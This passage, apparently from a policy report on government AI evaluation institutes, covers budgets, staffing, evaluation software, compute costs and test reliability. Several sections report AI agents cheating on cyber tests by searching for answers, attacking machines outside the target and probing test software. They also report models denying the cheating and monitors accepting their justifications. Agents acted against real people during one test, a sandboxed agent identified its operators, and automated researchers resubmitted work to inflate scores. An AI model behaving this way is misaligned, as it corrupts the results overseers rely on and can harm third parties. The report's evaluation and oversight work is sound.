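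Neither AISI nor the commission has published the average time from application to start date, so it is hard to say how much the class approvals sped up hiring. AISI more than tripled its technical staff in under two years, which would have been difficult under the ordinary rules. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, credited the arrangement with letting AISI compete for specialists who had offers from around the world.

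### Pay, and what the companies disclose

AISI's 2025 advertisements for researchers and engineers offered total pay of about £65,000 to £145,000, depending on experience. Much of that was a technical allowance on top of the civil service salary for the grade. The top of the range is worth about $195,000 at October 2026 exchange rates. That is about the same as the top of the standard American federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200 in 2025, which IFP uses in its cost model. CAISI can pay a few senior scientists more by using special hiring authorities.

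Companies pay far more for comparable work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who leads its work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary alone is 2.8 times the top of the ordinary federal scale. The post was unusually senior, so the cash gap for an ordinary research engineer is probably smaller, though shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary.

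Britain could afford to pay AISI's technical staff more. If all 100 earned the top advertised figure, their pay would come to £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of the 2025–26 allocation. Adding £100,000 to each person's pay would cost another £10 million. The main obstacle is that it is hard to pay a government engineer several times what other civil servants of the same rank earn. In the United States the budget is the tighter limit, because paying 30 people $100,000 more each would cost $3 million, nearly a third of CAISI's appropriation.

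Some skilled people do accept the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models, is head of AI safety at CAISI, and Transformer reports that the centre is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Such people may value the access, the mission or the influence on policy more than the salary. A government can recruit a few dozen of them this way, but it is less clear that it could recruit several hundred.

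OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not regularly publish how many people test their models for dangerous capabilities, what those teams cost or how much computing power they use. System cards describe tests and results, but not normally the budget behind them. American accounting rules, which apply to Anthropic's 2026 filing, require a listed company to report its total research and development costs, but it need not report evaluation as a separate item. Evaluation costs would also be hard to separate, because the same engineers may build a test one month and train a model on similar tasks the next.

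More is known about companies' total AI spending than about their spending on testing. In the House of Lords in July 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon put the leading companies' spending on AI at about £500 billion for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. AISI's planned £60 million is 0.012% of that. Most of the £500 billion goes on things like data centres, so the comparison shows how much companies could spend on evaluation, not that they outspend AISI on it.

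Governments are also starting to accept help in kind from the companies. The Treasury's October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to evaluate its donors' models. A similar gift to AISI would be more awkward, because AISI would then depend on a company's generosity to test that company's products.

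### Turnover and contractors

AISI has changed leaders and departments while growing. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. In July 2026 the new government of Andy Burnham abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Peers worried that the move would delay the institute's work. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models. The minister replied that a dedicated AI minister would now attend Cabinet.

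Then Leung, who had helped set up AISI and build its research teams, left her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

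There is no obvious sign that these changes interrupted testing. AISI published on GPT-6 Astra in September and on Zero Energy in December. Testing may suffer later if people who arrived under one leadership leave when their terms end. Headcount understates the loss of an experienced evaluator, because a replacement may need months to become as good at elicitation.

Contractors are another quick source of skilled people. AISI used SpecterOps for its first cyber ranges and has put out a tender for a cyber evaluation partner. A security firm that already employs experienced attackers can start work as soon as it has a contract, whereas AISI would have to persuade each of them to join the civil service. The firm can also pay them market rates.

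Contracting also has drawbacks. Some of the knowledge stays with the firm when the contract ends. AISI still needs the same scarce specialists to write a good specification and judge the finished range. A firm that also works for AI developers may have a conflict of interest. Government procurement is also slow, so a tender for one fixed piece of work may produce a range designed for the previous year's models. A standing contract, under which AISI can order new work as needed, would help more with this delay than with the other problems.

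### CAISSI's leadership since 2025

The American centre has had a harder time. In February 2025, a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, the press reported that its parent agency, NIST, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. The centre was only about a year old, so a large share of its staff were recent hires. It survived, and in June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, refocused it on national security and foreign models.

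In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's article links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Most people with experience of frontier models gained it at one of a few companies, and fewer of them will leave a well-paid job for a government post if having worked for a company the administration dislikes can get them removed within days.

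Chris Fall was leading the centre when the government responded to Mythos. His office played only a minor part in the administration's decisions to impose export controls on Anthropic's models and delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. ABC News reports that the director who replaced Burns resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

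Control of the centre has moved towards the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to report to the two men. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally.

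People disagree about whether this is bad for the centre. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. An evaluator with influence in the White House can more easily get its findings acted on, and CAISSI lacked that influence during the dispute over Mythos. But outsiders would have less reason to trust a favourable result, especially as the centre stopped publishing its model assessments in June.

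CAISI seems to have continued testing, but there are signs that it was achieving less than AISI. Two sources familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that it was still evaluating frontier models, as it had since the Biden administration. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence, because CAISI may have reported findings privately or concentrated on other questions, but a threefold difference in staff could easily produce such a result.

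Congress could make the centre harder to dismantle by writing it into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would do this and authorise $20 million a year. Members had wanted more, but a procedural rule limited them to a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A separate draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators would still have to provide the money. Legal status would give prospective employees better reason to expect their jobs to exist in three years, though a president could still replace the director.

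### What a larger CAISSI would cost

IFP estimates that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million. It based these figures on the staff needed for each duty that the administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement gave the centre. It checked its staffing estimates with members of evaluation organisations and against staffing at bodies such as AISI.

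The calculation begins with a salary of $195,200. IFP multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, a ratio taken from NIST's own accounts, and gets about $350,000 per person. In the equipped version, four groups of duties then account for $52 million:

- $3.5 million for bringing frontier expertise into government
- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the evaluations
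- $10.2 million for sharing findings, international standards and work with industry

Managers and support staff come on top. IFP adds 10% to the total staff cost for overheads, and then budgets contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the enlarged sum. If S is the cost of all staff, then

total = S × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × S

Working backwards from IFP's totals gives a rough idea of the organisation each would pay for.

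| | Limited | Equipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual cost | $26 million | $84 million |
| Staff cost implied | $20 million | $65 million |
| Number of staff implied | About 57 | About 184 |
| Contracts and grants implied | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing implied | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Main evaluations | Core tests of new American and foreign models for critical risks | A much wider set of tests, run more often |
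| Other work | Basic standards and little contact with industry | Work with intelligence agencies, incident reports, a leading part in international standards |

The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, which almost matches the limited version. Officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Congress provides only $20 million, CAISI's budget would fall short even of the version that IFP considers the minimum for a meaningful contribution.

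The centre could get money faster from sources outside the annual budget. IFP suggests drawing on the account that funds NIST's laboratories, about $1.1 billion a year, of which roughly 70% is flexible, or on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff. An annual budget request prepared early in 2026 pays for work that may continue until September 2027, about 20 months later. If the length of tasks models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 19-fold in that time. However, borrowed staff and one-off funds are temporary, as the modernisation loan was.

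The model calculates every cost as a multiple of pay. If CAISI doubled its salaries to come closer to what companies offer, the estimate for the equipped version would rise to $168 million, including twice as much for computing. The computing bill actually depends on how many models the centre tests and how long it runs them. IFP also acknowledges that the single salary it uses for all staff is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, errors that partly cancel out.

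A more serious problem is how long the tests last. IFP expects most of the early technical work to go into building evaluations, which "can run for many years before needing major updates". The centre could therefore hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

Models completed AISI's cyber ranges within months or even on first use, so the engineers who build such tests are already needed to build replacements and can't be moved to running them.

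Making a cyber test suite last three more years by lengthening its tasks would be impractical. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, its hardest tasks would have to be about 200 times as long. AISI's longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, so the new one would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Timing three experts on it would take some 7,300 hours. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per 2,000-hour working year, that would cost about $1.3 million, and the results would arrive more than a year after the experts started.

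Some of the centre's other tests should last longer. A check for whether a Chinese model repeats government propaganda remains useful as models get better at mathematics. The same may be true of some tests for hidden backdoors, though IFP calls designing them an open research problem. An old cyber suite also remains useful for weaker models. Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in July 2026, so a suite that has become too easy for the best American models can still measure the Chinese ones for some months. This is useful to the centre because it has a particular duty to assess foreign systems.

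The $84 million estimate could still be about right, because it already covers the cost of building tests and running them in the same year, but the saving expected in later years has to be dropped. The limited version is more vulnerable. With fewer than 60 people for everything, including management and standards, it would have few engineers to spare for replacing a range that is no longer useful while everyone else tested new models.

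## Software, test environments and automated evaluators

A small institute can test more models with the same engineers if it doesn't have to write all its own software. Since 2024, AISI has given away much of the software behind its tests, and other governments and non-profits now use it. Checking results is harder to share, and there is more of it to do because models cheat on tests and, in one case in July 2026, acted on the outside world during a test.

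To test a model on a simulated attack, an evaluator needs software that sends the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output, over and over. The commands have to run on an isolated machine. The evaluator also needs full records of every run, tools for reading them, and statistical methods for deciding how many runs are enough.

### One test in Inspect

AISI released Inspect, its open-source toolkit for running evaluations, in spring 2024. An evaluator writes each test as a short program that specifies a dataset, a solver, a scorer and, if the model will run commands, a sandbox.

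The dataset is a list of inputs, usually with the correct answer to each, called the target. One of AISI's introductory examples uses short stories. In one, Chloe moves some boots from the bathtub to the pantry, and the model has to say where they were at the beginning, so the target is "bathtub". In a hacking test, the input describes the challenge and the target is the hidden flag.

The solver is the procedure that gets from the input to an answer. For a simple question, it sends the text to the model and collects the reply. For AISI's example hacking test, the solver is an agent that works in a loop where the model reasons about its next step, issues a command, reads the result and starts again. The agent has a command line, a to-do list and three attempts to submit the flag. Evaluators do much of their elicitation through the solver, because they can change the prompt, the tools or the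 loop without changing the rest of the test.

The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. The example uses Docker, a common program that gives each run its own disposable system. The scorer then compares the model's answer with the target, and a simple text search is enough when the target is a flag.

Inspect records all this in a log, which evaluators can turn into tables for analysis. According to AISI's documentation, they can also limit the messages, tokens or seconds a model may use on each problem, retry runs that crashed, and set how many errors to allow before stopping the test. Because the model is separate from the other parts, they can run the same test on another company's model and compare the scores.

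### What a new institute can skip

AISI's companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and government institutions other than AISI have also adopted Inspect.

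In June 2026 AISI published an engineering playbook for the infrastructure around Inspect, which had taken it two years to build. The playbook has five layers:

- Evaluate: the framework for writing and running tests
- Isolate: ways to contain a model, matched to the risk of the test
- Connect: a system between researchers and the companies' models that keeps an audit trail and controls costs
- Run: researchers' machines, data and computing
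- Scale: supercomputer hosting for the largest open-weight models

A new institute can copy most of this, but it still has to supply the expertise and make the decisions.

| Part of the work | What AISI has published | What a new institute still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running tests | Inspect | Adapt prompts and tools to each new model |
| Test material | More than 200 public tests | Write private tests of dangerous abilities |
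| Isolation | Sandboxing software and guidance | Secure its own machines and decide what each test may reach |
| Transcripts | Inspect Scout and Transect | Define the behaviour of interest and check the labels |
| Statistics | optstop | Decide how precise a result has to be |
| Models | Designs for connecting to and hosting them | Negotiate access and pay for computing |

The public tests are the least useful part for finding dangerous abilities, because developers can train on them, even by accident. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that existing tools let evaluators concentrate on subject expertise and validation. Governments have the most trouble hiring for that work. A new institute could probably run standard benchmarks soon after it opened, but a range like Zero Energy would still take it months.

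Copying AISI's software is also not enough to isolate an agent. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of its research. A model that can tell it is in a government laboratory might behave differently there, so a sandbox has to limit what the model can learn about its surroundings as well as which systems it can access.

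### Long transcripts and uncertain scores

One AI research test that AISI analysed produced almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them all, or four months of full-time work.

AISI released Transect in October 2026 to make such records manageable. It builds on Inspect Scout, an earlier AISI tool for searching transcripts. Evaluators describe the task and the kinds of behaviour that interest them. An AI model then labels the stages of the run, and Transect puts the labels on a timeline with token use and the work of any sub-agents. A reviewer can go from a label to the passage it refers to.

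Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, tried this on the 13-million-token run. The agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing a paper, and there was little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A final score would not have shown this weakness. But evaluators can get different labels by choosing another judge model or rewording its instructions, so they can easily find what they expected. Transect therefore keeps the task description and the list of behaviours in a reusable file so that others can repeat the analysis.

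Evaluators also have to decide how often to repeat a test. For a single task, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n the number of runs. To bring the margin down to ten percentage points, an evaluator needs about 96 runs if the model succeeds half the time, but only about 18 if it succeeds 95% of the time. Anyone who fixes the same number of runs for every task in advance will waste some on the easy tasks and have too few for the uncertain ones.

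AISI wrote optstop to make this decision while the test is running, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains. The program estimates the range in which the true success rate probably lies, both for each task and for groups of tasks. It stops the runs when the range is narrow enough or further runs no longer change it. If the success rate appears to be below 1%, the program requires more data, because a single rare success may be the most important finding of a safety test.

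*Knowing When to Stop* reports that AISI tried optstop on public benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In 200-question tests with ten repeats, optstop cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. A team that can run a long network attack only ten times has far fewer runs to cut.

### Cheating

AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. It defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the scope of the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. Without being prompted, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would reveal the answer.

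| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates, from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, measure attempts to cheat, not inflated scores. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has made it into those results. The rates are lower bounds because AISI used another AI model to find the attempts, and it misses some.

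More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests. AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends more on the details of its training than on its ability. Cheating could still become a bigger problem for evaluators even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to notice.

Evaluators cannot rely on a model to say whether it cheated. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work, often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

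AI monitors also have weaknesses. *Hodoscope*, which introduces a tool for human reviewers, describes monitors that often accepted an agent's sophisticated justification for breaking the rules, possibly because agents and monitors are trained similarly. CAISI, the American centre, also uses AI tools to find cheating in its agent tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

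If a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which a model cheats, and it correctly flagged 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs, about seven more runs would contain undetected cheating. Those runs would hardly change an average over hundreds of runs, but undetected cheating could change the result on a cyber range, where a model may get only ten attempts and the main result is whether any attempt succeeds.

This checking delays results, so an evaluator under pressure to publish within days of a release will be tempted to check less. Even after checking, some results remain unreliable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

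### The nine-week pause

AISI discovered on 28 July 2026 that its agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system used for a cyber test. It found 19 such actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer was suspicious, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

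To see the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Both were common practice. But some tasks contained mistakes that made them look impossible within the rules, and nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. AISI admits in its *Incident Report* that it had accepted open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

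AISI had published its playbook, which includes advice on isolation, only the month before. As models improve, evaluators, including AISI itself, therefore have to reassess the safety of their test environments as well as the difficulty of their tests.

AISI stopped the related tests within about an hour of the alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work in the week of 1 October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). The pause lasted about nine weeks, counted from 28 July. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as in AISI's trend, it would have grown by roughly 37% in that time. AISI continued some testing, and on 28 September it published its simulated supply-chain tests of GPT-6 Astra.

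Several AISI teams worked on the repairs with help from the NCSC, tightening control of internet access, adding monitoring during the runs and changing how AISI designs its tests. The new controls will need staff too, since someone has to justify internet access for each test and respond when a monitor raises an alarm. The controls may also make tests less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet.

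The companies had similar problems. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing after AISI and the security firm Irregular both reported incidents with its models. AISI needs the companies' permission to test without safeguards, so an incident in its own laboratory could delay its testing and also lead the companies to withdraw access.

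### What AI agents can do for evaluators

AI could do more of the evaluation work if there are too few people and the transcripts are too long. Models already grade answers and label transcripts. Anthropic has tested how well they do the harder jobs of improving a model against a set of measurements and judging which research is worth doing.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. It then shared the result for the other four to build on.

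The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, raising a benchmark result from 40% to 70% achieves half the possible improvement. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that made the model worse at general tasks, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

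The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults and also worked on larger models. Twenty-eight safety researchers, given up to eight hours each to propose a method, together covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

The comparison favours the agents, because only they could learn from their failures. Their figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. Even so, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost only $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the cost of training. A researcher who used all eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200 for one idea.

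Elicitation is the nearest equivalent in an evaluator's work, because it is also a search for whatever raises a score. Agents could probably try far more prompts and tools on a new model than AISI's staff can. They would need close supervision, because they sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

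The agents depended on benchmarks that people had chosen and checked. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not generalise. This kind of automation therefore makes good tests more valuable but does not produce them. The earlier evidence on automated test design is discouraging, since METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

Models also do badly at judging research plans. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, which experienced researchers scored from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude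 Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun of the test, in which two other new models scored near chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. Even so, none of these models has shown good enough judgement for an institute to let it choose which test to run next.

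A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), found a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. The six models chose the same topics as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, rated the AI proposals furthest behind the researchers' work on chance of success. Evaluators also have to move from a topic to a concrete approach when they turn a general worry, such as one about network attacks, into a test that measures the risk.

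### Depending on the companies under examination

Public evaluators who automate their work will mostly use models from the companies they examine. An evaluator who uses an older Claude model to check a new one will miss any cheating that the older model does not recognise. The study of automated researchers had this weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the monitor. Anthropic ran both that study and TASTE, so much of the evidence on whether AI can do this work comes from a company that sells AI.

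Using a rival company's model as the judge reduces the problem, although models with similar training may share blind spots. It also means sending test material and transcripts to a company that might learn from them. If a supplier withdraws its model, by choice or on a government's orders, an evaluator could lose its tools as well as the model under test.

An institute can avoid both difficulties by running an open-weight model on its own computers. These models are some months behind the frontier, but that may matter less for checking than for attacking. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet and Opus were close in ability, so the result provides little evidence about a monitor that is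 half a year behind.

AISI also has research partnerships with the companies. According to its review of 2025, its agreement with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI under broader government agreements. These partnerships give a small institute knowledge it could not easily get elsewhere, but its researchers may be slower to criticise companies whose cooperation they need for their research.

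Human readers can estimate how much an AI monitor misses, without trusting the company that made it, by reading in full a random sample of the transcripts it passed as clean. If they find no cheating in 59 transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rest contain any, provided they would recognise it. At three hours per transcript, this check would take one specialist nearly five weeks for each model.

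## Computing power and the cost of a full test

Computing power did not limit most of the tests that public evaluators ran in 2026. Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average, less than an hour of a specialist's time. But the cost rises quickly as tasks get longer, and evaluators who save money by setting a small token budget underestimate the newest models.

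### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added software that compresses the earlier part of a long run. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

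*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at every task and received feedback on whether its answers were right in five of those attempts. It could submit an answer, reason further and submit another. The researchers added AISI's existing results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack.

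| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain over the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI hacking tasks | 71 | Not given | 50 million | Not given; all ten models still improving at the limit |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Not given | 100 million | Not given; three of five models still improving |
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
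| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

McFadyen and colleagues found only small gains on the two software benchmarks because they measured from the top of the usual range, when the models had already made most of the improvement. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, starts from a lower point and reports an improvement of about 25% on the same benchmarks between one million and 10 million tokens.

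Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. They help less with defensive tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents with larger budgets solved more attack problems but did not get meaningfully better at a defensive exercise, where they often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the important clue.

Evaluators can also get different scores from the same number of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split a token budget across ten short attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by less than three points, and three of the newer models did worse. Readers often can't tell which method an evaluator used. Of 61 published sources the researchers checked, 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not give the number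 of independent attempts per task.

### Why a small budget hides progress

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget stops models on the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested completed the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million, a model that could finish the attack and one that could barely start it would both fail.

Newer models make most of their gains on hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that each generation solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where they could make the comparison, and on four of them the gains were larger on harder tasks. A small computing budget leaves the easy tasks, which older models can also do, and removes many of the hard ones that would distinguish newer models from older ones.

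In AISI's July study, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time, from roughly two hours to 14 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months of progress. An evaluator who uses the smaller budget could therefore publish on the day of a model's release and still understate its time horizon by about a year of progress.

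The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, longer than any task in the suite. In May, AISI could not calculate a horizon without the smaller limit. For the July estimate, it used a statistical method that penalises extreme curves. This method produces an estimate even when there are few failures, but the estimate then depends partly on the method itself.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Even the slower trend is faster than one doubling every 4.7 months, probably because it covers a later period that includes GPT-5.5, but it rests on few models. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on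 about 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the average trend does not show.

### How fast the bill could grow

AISI compared the time that people need for a task with the fewest tokens that any model used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two quantities followed a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a

AISI put the exponent, a, at roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which means a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

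With horizons doubling every 4.7 months, an evaluator who wants to keep testing models at the edge of their ability has to make the tasks 5.9 times as long each year. The tokens needed for each run then grow by a factor of between 3.5 (5.9^0.7) and 5.9 a year. To keep the cost of each run steady, the price per token has to fall by between 71% (1 − 1/3.5) and 83% (1 − 1/5.9) a year.

AISI also gives round figures that imply a much steeper rise: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. From a minute to an hour, the time grows 60-fold and the tokens about 1,000-fold, so the exponent is about 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour week, it is about 1.9.

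| Relationship between tokens and human time | Growth in tokens needed per year | Fall in price needed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponent of 0.7 | 3.5 times | 71% |
| Exponent of 1.0 | 5.9 times | 83% |
| AISI's round figures (exponent of 1.7 to 1.9) | 20 to 27 times | 95% to 96% |

"Thousands" and "millions" are loose terms, but even 9,000 tokens for a one-minute task and one million for a one-hour task would give an exponent of 1.15. AISI had not published the full analysis in July, so it is unclear why the figures differ. The fitted range is the safer guide for tasks of up to a day or so, because it comes from measured runs. For tasks that take weeks, the cost could be much higher than that range implies.

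Token needs also depend on how fast horizons double. If horizons doubled every 91 days, token needs would grow seven- to 16-fold a year. But models may learn to do the same work with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer output tokens on tasks they could solve, with one of the largest savings on hacking tasks.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best model available rose between three- and 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI arrived at roughly the same range for the fall, but warned that the decline might slow. Both estimates of the fall assume that the buyer switches to a newer, cheaper model that does equally well, which an evaluator can't do because the expensive new model is the one that needs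 testing.

The data end in November 2025 and come mostly from short questions. For software work, which is closer to an agent test, the main analysis covered only 13 models, and its margin of error was wide enough that costs may not have fallen. Fortune (2026) reports a similar problem with recent market averages, which fell partly because customers moved to simpler models.

List prices for the top models rose in 2026 and then fell. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $10, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI also charged $10 for GPT-6 Astra. In November both companies released successors at $8.

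For a long agent run, the price of cached tokens matters more. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole record of its work so far, and the developer charges less for the cached tokens, which the model has already processed. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, noted that OpenAI cut this charge from $1 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A run of 50 million tokens, of which 95% are cached, 4% are new input and 1% are output, would cost $92.50 with the older model and $55 with the newer one, a fall of 41%. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, where cached tokens cost $0.20 per million, the same run would cost $45.50.

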